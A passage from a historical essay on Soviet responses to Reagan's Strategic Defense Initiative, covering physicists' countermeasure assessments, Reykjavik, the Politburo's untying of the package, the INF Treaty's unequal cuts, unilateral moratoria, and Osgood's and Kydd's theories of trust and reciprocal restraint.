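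### The physicists' advice

Soviet physicists had already argued over similar projects in their own country. Velikhov recalled that Soviet researchers began work on lasers and particle beams to destroy warheads in the late 1960s, and that the government stopped it around 1972 after senior scientists wrote a frank critique, though work on the Terra-3 laser continued until 1978. Around 1980 the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomei proposed to Brezhnev a fleet of orbiting interceptors much like the later American Phase I. A commission under a deputy defence minister rejected it. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) gives cost and vulnerability as the reasons. Velikhov called these disputes vaccinations against the enthusiasm that followed Reagan's speech.

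In 1983 the Military-Industrial Commission asked Velikhov to assess beam weapons, with a panel that included military and industry representatives as well as scientists. Although the ministries kept the Skif laser project alive throughout, the panel forecast no prototypes before about 2000. Podvig bases his account of the forecast on a Soviet memorandum of December 1986 and a 2002 interview with Nikolai Detinov, who had worked on Soviet arms-control policy. The panel did not say that such weapons were impossible, but its forecast meant that for perhaps 15 years the most likely American defence would use rockets, which Soviet planners knew how to counter.

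Velikhov also led a public effort. He and Sagdeev had been in Washington in March 1983, discussing space weapons with American scientists who did not know that Reagan's speech was coming. They read about it in newspapers on the flight home and decided to assess the plan themselves. Their group became the core of the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, which Velikhov founded and Sagdeev later chaired. It finished a first draft of its assessment that summer. Sagdeev says the group advised the government not to build the same kind of system but to prepare countermeasures in case they were needed, both passive ones to fool the defence and active ones to attack it. The defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin led the study group with Sagdeev, and the two of them and Velikhov edited a book on the subject, published in English in 1986.

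The Committee had close American contacts. In November 1983 leaders of the Federation of American Scientists, a disarmament group founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, flew to Moscow and Tbilisi for talks. *Space weapons*, by Garwin, Pike and Velikhov, paired an American technical critique of space-based defence with a Soviet essay on strategic stability. Opponents of SDI cited the Committee's work in Congress. These exchanges helped each group to check its physics, but the Americans involved were largely critics of SDI already, so their agreement with the Soviet scientists is weaker evidence than an independent review would have been.

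### How cheap was cheap?

Soviet estimates of how much cheaper countermeasures would be varied widely. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, quoted a Soviet claim of January 1985 that an efficient set of countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 per cent as much as SDI, in *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*. According to von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, Velikhov's group persuaded Gorbachev that a tenth of the American spending would be enough. According to the Los Angeles Times, Velikhov told reporters in December 1985 that the Soviet response would be twice as cost-effective as SDI, which implies roughly half the cost for the same effect. Nobody can have calculated all three figures from the same plans, and they were claims made to win an argument, but in all of them countermeasures were cheaper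 than SDI.

The CIA instead estimated, in constant 1982 roubles, what Soviet factories would have to produce.

| Soviet response | What it would buy | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| More long-range missiles | Ten years of production at full existing capacity, carrying about 11,500 warheads | 73 billion, about twice what the CIA expected Moscow to spend on them anyway |
| Bombers with cruise missiles | 320 bombers, tankers and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 billion, about two and a half times the expected spending |
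| Ground-launched anti-satellite rockets | From a few hundred to 1,200, with radars | Under 10 billion to 25 billion |
| Space mines | About 60 | 6 billion |
| Ground-based missile defence | 3,200 nuclear-armed interceptors, with radars | 50 billion |

By these figures, overwhelming SDI with new missiles would have cost more than a nationwide ground-based defence, even though about half the money was for missiles that Moscow already planned to buy. Attacking satellites was the cheap option. The figures cannot be compared with the cost of a Soviet copy of SDI, because the CIA priced only the extra heavy rockets needed to launch a space-based defence. It also did not judge whether any of these forces would work. It concluded that a limited response would barely affect the Soviet economy, but that public claims of a quick and cheap answer probably understated the cost of anything larger.

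The CIA also found that building missiles at the highest possible rate would conflict with fitting new decoys to missiles already in production, because factories would have to stop changing the design. Protivodeystviye, the Soviet programme of 1987, mostly avoided this problem by planning to improve missiles rather than build more of them.

The Heritage Foundation objected that the comparison held only for its time, since technology and doctrine keep changing, and costs change with them. This is fair, and a better sensor could overturn the result, as the decoy example shows. But attackers can also improve their decoys, so defence would not necessarily win.

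### Sakharov's case against the package

Andrei Sakharov concluded from the same physics that the Soviet Union should drop the package linking missile cuts to SDI, and he argued for this at a forum in Moscow from 14 to 16 February 1987. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, then became the country's best-known dissident and spent almost seven years in internal exile, until December 1986. American visitors may have encouraged him. Three days before the forum, in a conversation recorded by the KGB, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists urged him to tell Gorbachev to ignore SDI, and Sakharov replied that he had been thinking along the same lines.

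In speeches whose text he gave to Time magazine, Sakharov called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French border fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. He listed the familiar countermeasures and added that an enemy could disable the satellites before a war became nuclear. He also rejected the common Soviet fear that a leaky shield could still stop a weakened retaliation. He argued that the retaliation might not be very weak, and that almost every flaw that made SDI useless against a first strike would remain.

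Supporters of the package had a serious reply, which Sakharov set out himself. If Moscow agreed to deep cuts and Washington then deployed a defence, a system too thin to stop the existing Soviet force might stop the reduced one. Sakharov answered that the United States was unlikely to deploy once disarmament had begun, because SDI would lose popularity and Congress would resist. If it did deploy, Moscow could halt its cuts, speed up production of mobile and cruise missiles, and build space mines and other anti-satellite weapons. Many of the new missiles would be worth having anyway, since they would replace missiles in silos that an accurate first strike could destroy. He thought this response would cost about as much as keeping the package and continuing the arms race.

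So in the worst case the Soviet Union would be no worse off than if it had refused a deal, and in the likelier case it would gain large missile cuts. The weak point is timing, because Moscow would have to notice an American deployment early and rebuild its missile force faster than the defence grew, and Sakharov offered no schedule for this. But his proposal was safer than it sounds, because the defence would have needed years of visible launches.

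Other Soviet experts were divided, at least in public. Sakharov reported that Velikhov and Kokoshin argued at length against some of his ideas at the forum. Yet von Hippel and colleagues, including Sagdeev, write that Velikhov and Sagdeev had been making the same case as Sakharov to Gorbachev. Both accounts may be true, since the package was still official policy when the forum met, and Gorbachev untied the INF talks from it two weeks later. Pravda, the party newspaper, reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but left out his criticism of the package.

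### Why the argument took so long to persuade

Soviet leaders had heard much of this by the end of 1983 but still approved a matching programme in 1985. Physics Today's *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (2009), summarising Hoffman's research, reports that Velikhov urged Gorbachev in 1985 not to compete. Westwick quotes Sagdeev as later remarking, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

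One weakness of the case for countermeasures was that it depended on what American engineers would achieve, and Soviet leaders had seen them produce one unexpected weapon after another since the atomic bomb. Even Sakharov did not expect either side to stop research, because nobody could rule out a surprise. The case became stronger as SDI became more definite. In 1983 Soviet scientists were assessing a speech, but by 1987 they knew the details of a projected system that relied on rocket interceptors and could design countermeasures against it.

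Countermeasures also addressed only one of the Soviet fears. Decoys could help warheads get through a defence, but they could not protect cities from lasers in orbit. The physicists had encouraged this second fear. A 1983 draft by the Sagdeev and Kokoshin group warned that a space-based system could be "a direct weapon of attack", and its published report included a chapter on strikes against ground targets. Leaders who read the Committee's work could therefore find reasons in it for both calm and alarm. Sakharov's edited text briefly addresses the danger, although Westwick writes that he did not. Sakharov thought missiles stationed in space would carry much lighter warheads than ground-based ones of similar cost, and that lasers able to start fires from 100 km away would be unreliable. Sagdeev compared using such weapons to throwing stones from a glass house.

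### Why it needs a large surviving arsenal

Decoys do little for a country with few warheads left after a first strike. The invented country in the earlier example has 500 surviving warheads, and its rival can shoot down all of them. If it adds nine convincing decoys for each warhead, it sends 5,000 objects. The defence still hits 500, but only about 50 of those are real warheads, so about 450 get through. If only 20 warheads survived, nine decoys for each would make 200 objects, and the defence could stop them all.

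The Soviet Union was in the stronger position, with thousands of warheads, submarines and mobile missiles, and factories that could make more. It could halve its strategic forces without making a thin American defence effective. This argument is less reassuring as cuts go deeper. Velikhov's committee later found that the nuclear balance could be stable with arsenals at 5 per cent of their existing size, but that the transition would require new single-warhead missiles, which are less attractive targets. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Velikhov called a complete shield against missiles unachievable, yet insisted that the superpowers could eliminate nuclear weapons only if they also severely limited missile defence.

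## Why did Gorbachev separate missile cuts from SDI and accept the larger share of them?

At Reykjavik in October 1986 Gorbachev refused to cut missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. Less than five months later he offered to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles alone. In December 1987 he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Soviet records suggest that he made the offer mainly to restart stalled negotiations and win over Western Europe, and that he thought it was safe because the missiles added little to Soviet security.

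### The plan to abolish nuclear weapons

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that all nuclear powers give up their nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage, lasting five to eight years, the superpowers would halve their strategic arms and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all five countries would eliminate short-range weapons and stop nuclear tests. From 1995 they would destroy whatever remained. The plan also called for a ban on space weapons, which Reagan was unlikely to accept.

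The 1986 nuclear abolition plan came from the military rather than from Gorbachev's reform-minded advisers. Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had a few officers draft it in secret from the spring of 1985. They had most of it ready by midsummer, about when the leadership approved the programme to match SDI, but held it back until after Gorbachev met Reagan at Geneva in November.

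The General Staff had its own reasons to want fewer nuclear weapons in Europe. Warsaw Pact doctrine required armies to advance 150 km a day, but Soviet military studies from 1968 and 1972 found that on a radioactive battlefield they could not advance even 50 km a day, and that most of the soldiers would die. Nuclear weapons would therefore cancel the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms-control expert, later recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that if the Americans happened to accept nuclear abolition, the Soviet side could make full use of that advantage. The plan's drafters thought acceptance very unlikely and valued the plan partly as propaganda.

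Gorbachev took the General Staff's plan more seriously. His spokesman Andrei Grachev later wrote that by adopting it, Gorbachev trapped his military into supporting deep cuts. Anatoly Chernyaev, later one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at all costs, since "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". In his memoirs, however, Chernyaev called the plan mainly military propaganda.

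Reagan liked the idea. When his advisers briefed him, he asked why the world should wait until 2000, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Weinberger thought Gorbachev's real aim was to stop SDI, and most of the allies objected because NATO relied on American nuclear weapons. Reagan's reply of 22 February addressed only the missiles in Europe. Gorbachev concluded that the West had dismissed the plan as propaganda, but he also learned from the reply which part of the plan Washington was willing to discuss separately.

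### What ended the Reykjavik talks

Gorbachev suggested a quick meeting with Reagan in September 1986. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006), he told his staff on 4 October to prepare proposals with "breakthrough potential" that took American interests into account. The Americans did not expect such proposals, and Shultz treated the meeting as preparation for a later summit in his briefing for Reagan.

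On the morning of 11 October Gorbachev offered to halve strategic arms, eliminate intermediate-range missiles in Europe and limit those in Asia. In return, both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to laboratories. He also dropped the old demand to count British and French nuclear forces on the Western side. The delegations soon agreed that each country would keep no intermediate-range warheads in Europe and 100 elsewhere. But Gorbachev had offered the proposals as a package, so this agreement depended on the outcome of the argument over SDI.

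The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1986) reproduces the written texts that the two sides had exchanged by the last afternoon. During the discussion itself, Gorbachev proposed the Soviet clause on what would happen after ten years.

| Question | Soviet position | Final American text |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Not for ten years | Not for ten years |
| Work on missile defence during those years | No tests of space-based parts in space, only in laboratories | Research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
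| First five years | Halve strategic arms | Halve strategic arms |
| Second five years | Eliminate the remaining strategic arms | Eliminate all ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both | Either side may deploy defences unless they agree otherwise |

The disagreement about the second five years mattered because the American text would have spared bombers and their cruise missiles, but it did not last long. Reagan said he had thought the Soviets cared mostly about ballistic missiles, and that he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

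The remaining issue was testing. The Reagan administration had adopted a reading of the ABM Treaty that was broader than its plain wording and allowed tests of new technologies in space. If the two governments had promised only to do what the treaty permitted, each could have followed its own reading. Gorbachev therefore insisted on wording that confined tests to the "laboratory."

Each man then explained why he could not give way. In the State Department record, Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, that his conservative critics were already "kicking his brains out", and that he was asking for a favour. Gorbachev answered that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but people in Moscow would call him a fool if he accepted Reagan's request. He feared that the United States would test in space for ten years while both countries scrapped their weapons,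 and then be ready to deploy. Reagan replied that there would be no missiles left by then for the defence to stop.

Gorbachev's final demand was narrower than his talk of laboratories suggests. He said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space, but Reagan refused. The American record ends with a polite exchange about Nancy Reagan. The Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), also has Reagan telling Gorbachev, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway."

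Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, thinks the restriction would not have hurt the programme. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he writes that it had enough unsolved problems to keep its scientists busy in laboratories for many years, and that the word "laboratory" left plenty of room for interpretation. But Washington could hardly have been ready to deploy a defence after ten years, as the American text allowed, without first testing the parts in space. The dispute was therefore about more than wording, even if neither country was close to having a working system.

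Yonas also suggests that Gorbachev was really trying to restrain his own arms industry, which was preparing to launch the Skif-DM laser mock-up. Podvig's evidence that Soviet leaders struggled to resist the industry gives this some support. But Gorbachev did not need Reagan's signature to cancel a Soviet experiment, and the Soviet side cancelled most of the Skif-DM tests a few months later without it. Yonas admits that nobody can know what Gorbachev was thinking.

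On 30 October the Politburo discussed a softer position that would allow tests in the air and at ground sites but not in space. Testing in space was the point on which the talks had failed, so Savranskaya and Blanton go too far when they write that Gorbachev had by then "largely accepted" Reagan's formula. In Vienna in November, Shevardnadze presented new Soviet ideas about permitted tests, but Shultz would not discuss them.

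### The Politburo meeting of 26 February 1987

Early in February a group of prominent Americans, including former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow. Akhromeyev told them that the Soviet Union was ready to move ahead, but only on the basis of the package. They replied that the package made progress impossible. Sakharov made the same argument from the Soviet side at the Moscow forum later that month.

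Yakovlev's memorandum of 25 February developed the Americans' point. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he argued that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels, had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office. Only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement in that time. He also argued that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing after its own moratorium, which would damage its reputation in Europe unless it had something better to announce.

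The Politburo met the next day, the day of the first Soviet test. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) contains the Gorbachev Foundation's notes of the discussion, which are condensed but show who argued for what.

Gorbachev began by saying that the Geneva talks were reaching a dead end and proposed inviting Shultz to Moscow. Andrei Gromyko was the first to suggest taking the SS-20s out of the package. He called this a step backwards but thought it might bring a partial agreement, since he doubted that Washington had the sense to accept a comprehensive one. His suggestion carried weight because, as foreign minister, he had helped link the three sets of talks. It may not have been spontaneous, as the National Security Archive thinks the leaders had probably reached a preliminary decision before the session.

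Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking official, pressed hardest to offer cuts in medium-range missiles "at once", arguing that this would win over public opinion and that "our defense will not be weaker as a result". Gorbachev agreed that they needed to repair the damage from the renewed testing. He also wanted to offer to cut 1,000 of the country's most powerful missiles, and warned that Western Europe would not otherwise agree to remove the Pershings.

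Ligachev then asked what the Soviet Union would lose by separating the SS-20s. "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI," Gorbachev replied. He meant that the missiles were useful for bargaining, because Washington wanted them gone and Moscow could gain some influence over SDI by making their removal conditional on limits to the programme. Ligachev did not change his mind.

Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, reminded the others about the French and British missiles. The Soviets had long objected that the zero option left those missiles out of the count. Gorbachev told Sokolov that he was losing sight of the politics. "There will be no war with Britain or France," he said, and removing the medium-range missiles would change "absolutely nothing". In other words, he thought the SS-20s had some value in the negotiations but very little as weapons.

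The National Security Archive writes that everyone present, including Sokolov, spoke in favour of untying the package. But the notes record only Sokolov's reminder, which sounds more like an objection.

Shevardnadze supported an early decision because nuclear tests weakened trust, however the government justified them, and the government had to "compensate with something". When Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, said that the Europeans had supported the renewed testing, Shevardnadze answered that only France had. He added that the leadership still had no final position on which weapons to allow in space. Gorbachev also wondered whether they could trade the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were fighting. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador in Washington for more than two decades, said that the Americans wanted neither.

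In summing up, Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union was "doomed" to deal with the United States, that competition would continue, and that Moscow should not expect arms cuts to leave it with a weaker opponent. He then said again that the renewal of nuclear tests was working against the Soviet Union, and concluded, "Therefore, let's untie the package." He also wanted to respond to hints from Thatcher, Kohl and the French president, François Mitterrand, and to draw them away from American influence. He planned a statement for mid-March but made it on 28 February, two days after this discussion.

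The participants talked about European opinion more than anything else. Nobody in the notes mentions the missiles' cost. Gorbachev raised SDI as a reason to keep the package, which complicates Savranskaya and Blanton's claim that his fear of SDI had faded by early 1987. He still wanted to slow SDI, but had decided that the SS-20s were worth more as the basis of an agreement.

### The dispute over the Oka

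The most controversial Soviet concession came in April, when Shultz visited Moscow. He wanted the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles as well, including the Oka, a new mobile missile that NATO called the SS-23. The Soviets had tested the Oka only to 400 km, below the treaty's planned minimum range of 500 km. Shultz argued that if the treaty left it out, the United States would have to station similar missiles in Europe. On 13 April Shevardnadze agreed in principle to include shorter-range missiles, and Gorbachev confirmed this the next day. Gorbachev complained to Shultz that the Americans kept demanding more.

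Gorbachev and Shevardnadze made this decision without the military. Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but they invited him only for the later part, on strategic arms, and did not tell him what they had conceded. Newspaper reports suggested that he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that Akhromeyev had sat next to Gorbachev during the negotiations on these weapons, but the transcripts contradict this. Gorbachev did not mention the concession when he reported to the Politburo on 16 April, and announced it there only on 9 July.

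Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". In late May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with the more loyal Dmitry Yazov. Akhromeyev recalled that officers who kept criticising the concession faced threats of party discipline, and that the military gave in only about a week before the Washington summit.

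The military's technical argument for keeping the Oka was weaker than it sounded. According to papers from Kataev's collection that Savranskaya and Blanton cite, Akhromeyev himself briefed the five agency heads on the missile's range on 16 October. The briefing material listed a range of up to 600 km with a modification called Oka-U, well within the range the treaty covered, and recommended not telling the Americans. It also suggested lowering the treaty's floor to 400 km to include Lance-2, a planned American missile. The floor stayed at 500 km, so Moscow lost the Oka without stopping Lance-2. The officers' complaint about procedure was much stronger, since Gorbachev had given up a modern weapon without consulting the people responsible for it.

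### What each side destroyed

In July Gorbachev also agreed to give up the 100 warheads that the Reykjavik terms would have left in Asia. The treaty he and Reagan signed on 8 December 1987 therefore banned American and Soviet INF missiles worldwide. An official history of the inspections, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, confirms the missile totals below. The launcher figures are from the Acronym Institute, and the warhead figures are from a radio address by Reagan, published by the Reagan Library (1987).

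| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range missiles | 957 | 169 |
| All missiles | 1,846 | 846 |
| Launchers | 825 | 289 |
| Deployed warheads given up | about 1,600 | about 400 |

The Soviet Union therefore destroyed about 2.2 times as many missiles and gave up about four times as many deployed warheads. The warhead ratio is higher mainly because each SS-20 carried three warheads. Of the Soviet missiles, 654 were SS-20s, 718 were SS-12s (an older shorter-range type) and 239 were Okas. Most of the difference between the two countries' missile totals came from the shorter-range missiles, which Washington had brought into the talks so that they couldn't be used to get around the treaty.

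The Soviet side had long resisted foreign inspectors, but in March 1987 it proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the United States would accept on its own territory. Under the treaty, each country declared its missiles and sites, and the other sent inspectors to check the figures, watch the destruction and visit at short notice. Inspectors also kept permanent watch outside a former missile plant in each country. American teams observed every Soviet elimination, ending with the last two SS-20s in May 1991. The two sides had carried out 1,391 inspections, 851 of them American, by the time inspections ended in 2001. The treaty lasted until 2019.

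### Why unequal cuts could still make sense

The Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States, so it had to destroy more for the two to reach equal levels. If each had destroyed 846, the United States would have had none left and the Soviet Union 1,000, which NATO would never have accepted. Moscow had to choose between the larger cut and no agreement, which would have left the American missiles in Europe.

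Those missiles were far more dangerous to the Soviet Union than the SS-20s were to the United States. Moscow was trading weapons that threatened America's allies for the removal of weapons that threatened its own country. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Soviet officers who supported the treaty made this argument because they thought the Pershings were the missiles most likely to turn a local conflict into a general nuclear war.

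The treaty also left Soviet deterrence of the United States intact, because it did not limit the strategic missiles, submarines and bombers on which that deterrence rested. Before Reykjavik, negotiators had been discussing ceilings of 5,500 to 6,400 warheads on strategic ballistic missiles alone. Even at the lower figure, the Soviet Union would have kept more than three times as many warheads as it gave up under the INF Treaty, and it could have aimed some of them at Western Europe. In this sense the SS-20s were surplus, although they were modern and expensive.

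Some Western critics thought the bargain favoured Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *INF Arms Control* discussed the earlier proposal to leave each side 100 warheads, under which the Soviet Union would have given up more than six deployed warheads for every American one. It still warned that Moscow wanted to separate Western Europe from the American nuclear guarantee and that the deal would help. The General Staff had hoped for something similar when it drafted the abolition plan, since Soviet tanks and troops would count for more with fewer nuclear weapons in Europe.

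The remaining objection, from Soviet critics, was that Britain and France kept their nuclear forces. Gorbachev's answer relied on his judgement that neither country would attack, rather than on any limit to their capabilities. A cautious planner would not usually accept that, but he was not relying on their good intentions alone, because the Soviet Union could still have retaliated against both with its strategic missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF ‘Hearings’*, Ligachev, Shevardnadze and Yazov all defended the treaty in televised ratification hearings in February 1988, against critics they did not name.

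### Strategic arms and START I

Gorbachev had hoped that the INF agreement would lead quickly to a treaty halving strategic arms before Reagan left office in January 1989. It did not, partly because he still tied strategic cuts to continued adherence to the ABM Treaty. In October 1987 he told Reagan that the last obstacle was how long both sides would promise to stay in that treaty. He wanted ten years, the period Reagan had offered at Reykjavik, but the Americans had since reduced their offer to seven.

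Shevardnadze dropped the link between missile cuts and SDI in September 1989. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The treaty limited each country to 1,600 deployed strategic missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and required the Soviet Union to halve its force of SS-18s, the heavy missiles that worried American planners most. Gorbachev had offered the same cut in SS-18s at Reykjavik. Each side could actually deploy more than 6,000 warheads, because the rules counted a bomber with only gravity bombs and short-range missiles as carrying one warhead.

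In June 1991, Soviet negotiators stated that START could work only as long as both countries observed the ABM Treaty. Moscow had earlier demanded limits on missile defence before it would agree to cuts. Now it would make the cuts first and reserve the right to stop if Washington built a defence, much as Sakharov had recommended in 1987.

### Retreat or reassessment?

Reagan's supporters explained the INF Treaty as a Soviet retreat under pressure. Reagan said in December 1987 that the Soviets had "stonewalled" his 1981 zero option, but that his administration had been patient and persistent. The outcome partly supports this reading. Moscow gave up its demands over British and French forces, its remaining missiles in Asia, the link to SDI and finally the Oka missile. In return, the United States agreed to remove its missiles, and Kohl promised, outside the treaty, to scrap West Germany's 72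 Pershing IAs. Gorbachev had also told colleagues before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union would lose a new stage of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capacity.

However, pressure does not explain the timing very well. The Soviets first responded to the Pershings, in 1983, by walking out of the talks. Dobrynin, who watched this from Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" and made the Soviet leadership dig in. Pressure also does not explain why Gorbachev sometimes offered more than Washington had asked for, since a government that was only retreating would have given up as little as it could. He did so on inspections, and in April 1987 he proposed abolishing both classes of missile worldwide before Shultz had instructions to discuss it.

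Gorbachev's reassessment had limits too. Savranskaya and Blanton emphasise the trust that grew out of Geneva and Reykjavik, but in February 1987 Gorbachev still expected rivalry with Washington and suspected it of stalling on SDI. He had, however, revised his estimates of the danger of war in Europe and of how much the SS-20s did to prevent it. The American deployments gave him something to gain by giving up those missiles, and his new estimates made the exchange acceptable.

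SDI contributed much less to the INF agreement than the White House believed. According to the State Department, National Security Council staff credited SDI two days after Reykjavik with getting the Soviets "talking seriously" about deep cuts. But the two sides had already agreed at Reykjavik to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and the quarrel over SDI stopped them from signing. If SDI had brought Gorbachev to the agreement, he should have held out for limits on it in return for his missiles, but he gave them up without obtaining any.

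## What did the Soviet Union cut on its own, and how did the West respond?

The INF Treaty required something of both countries, though more of the Soviet Union. Between 1983 and 1991 Soviet leaders also took several steps on their own. They stopped testing anti-satellite weapons, halted nuclear tests for nineteen months, and promised to cut the armed forces by half a million men. The Reagan and Bush administrations mostly declined to do the same. Western policy eventually changed, but slowly, and often because Congress or an ally pushed for it.

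### Osgood's scheme and the satellite moratorium

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood had described how such steps might end an arms race. His scheme is known as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government announces a small concession in advance, as part of a wider effort to lower tension, and invites the rival to reply with a concession of its own choosing. It carries out the step on schedule even if the rival doesn't reply, and in a form the rival can verify. It then takes more steps, making them larger if the rival responds. Throughout, it keeps its ability to retaliate and firmly resists any attempt to take advantage. Osgood reasoned that mutual fear drives an arms race upwards one move at a time, so a patient series of concessions might bring it down the same way.

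Andropov took the earliest Soviet step on 18 August 1983, when he told a group of visiting American senators that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as other countries also held back. The Soviet Union gave up little by this promise, because its own interceptor had been in service for years, while the American one, a missile launched from an F-15 fighter, had not yet flown. The Soviet arms industry also kept developing new anti-satellite weapons, including the Kontakt rocket. The Reagan administration continued its anti-satellite programme, and in September 1985 an F-15 destroyed an old American satellite.

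Reagan had refused to reciprocate, but in December 1985 Congress barred tests of the missile against objects in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested a similar weapon. American restraint would last as long as Soviet restraint did, which is close to what Osgood had in mind. Congress kept the ban in place, and the Air Force gave up the missile in 1988. John Tirman, a writer on arms control interviewed in Russian Peace and Democracy's *John Tirman (unilateral initiatives)* (1994), included the ban among the steps by which Congress regained influence over foreign policy. Congress had reasons for the ban besides the Soviet moratorium. The missile was over budget, and many members thought the United States had more to lose from a contest in shooting down satellites because it relied on them heavily.

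### Nineteen months without nuclear tests

On 28 July 1985, two weeks after the Soviet leadership secretly approved its programme to match SDI, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests. The halt would run from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, to 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States stopped too. He extended it four times and kept to it until February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a United Nations study of one-sided arms control.

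American officials had several reasons for refusing. They remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had stopped Soviet tests in 1958 and abruptly resumed them three years later. Some thought the Soviets had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before the halt, and Reagan told reporters that they had "finished their tests". A joint halt would also have hampered the Americans more, because they were renewing their nuclear forces with a new bomber and a new land-based missile while Soviet modernisation had slowed.

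Some officials also suspected, with some reason, that the moratorium was a move against SDI. A Soviet paper prepared for Reykjavik explained how limits on nuclear tests could hold back American beam weapons. One of these, the X-ray laser, was to draw its power from a nuclear explosion, so developing it required nuclear tests.

The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium did not help. Reagan received the letter only a day before the Soviet news agency published the decision. Jack Matlock, then Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, later wrote that Moscow usually did this when it expected no agreement. Washington acted similarly, hurrying out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure an explosion at the Nevada test site so that it could announce the offer first. The Soviet news agency dismissed the offer as a distraction.

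Soviet and American experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss nuclear testing, and full negotiations began that winter. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions entered into force in 1990. But the talks dealt mainly with better ways of checking the old limits, which Reagan had wanted from the start, rather than the complete halt to testing that Gorbachev had proposed.

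Collins (1998), in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War*, credits the moratorium with starting to wear down Western distrust, because Gorbachev kept it up despite American refusals. Other scholars cited by Bidgood and Revill find that it improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, the allies and a few of Reagan's officials. Its clearest effect on policy may have been in Moscow, where the prospect of ending it helped persuade the Politburo to untie the package.

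### When is it safe to move first?

The moratorium followed most of Osgood's rules, but American officials dismissed it as propaganda. They reasoned that a hostile government could have done the same, since it could resume testing whenever it liked. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory around this difficulty in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In Kydd's theory, a peaceful state would rather see both sides hold back than exploit a rival that has disarmed, while a hostile state would rather exploit the rival. Each government knows its own preferences but can only guess at the other's. It can prove that it is peaceful only by a costly signal, an act with losses or risks that a hostile state would not accept.

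A simple calculation shows how much trust a peaceful state needs before it cuts its forces. Let *R* be the value it places on mutual restraint, *T* the value of arming while the rival holds back, *P* the value of both arming, and *S* the value of holding back while the rival arms. For a peaceful state *R* is larger than *T*, and normally *P* is larger than *S*. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will reciprocate. The expected values are then:

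- holding back: *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*
- arming: *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*

Holding back is at least as good as arming when *p*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*). The left side is what the state gains by restraint if the rival turns out to be trustworthy, and the right side is what it loses if the rival does not, each weighted by its probability. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

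Suppose *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0. The threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds, so the state should cut only if it thinks the rival is at least twice as likely to reciprocate as not. Now suppose the state chooses a cut that leaves it nearly as secure even if the rival keeps arming, so that *S* rises to 1.5. The threshold falls to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one third. A government that withdraws some of its tanks but keeps a large nuclear arsenal is in roughly this position.

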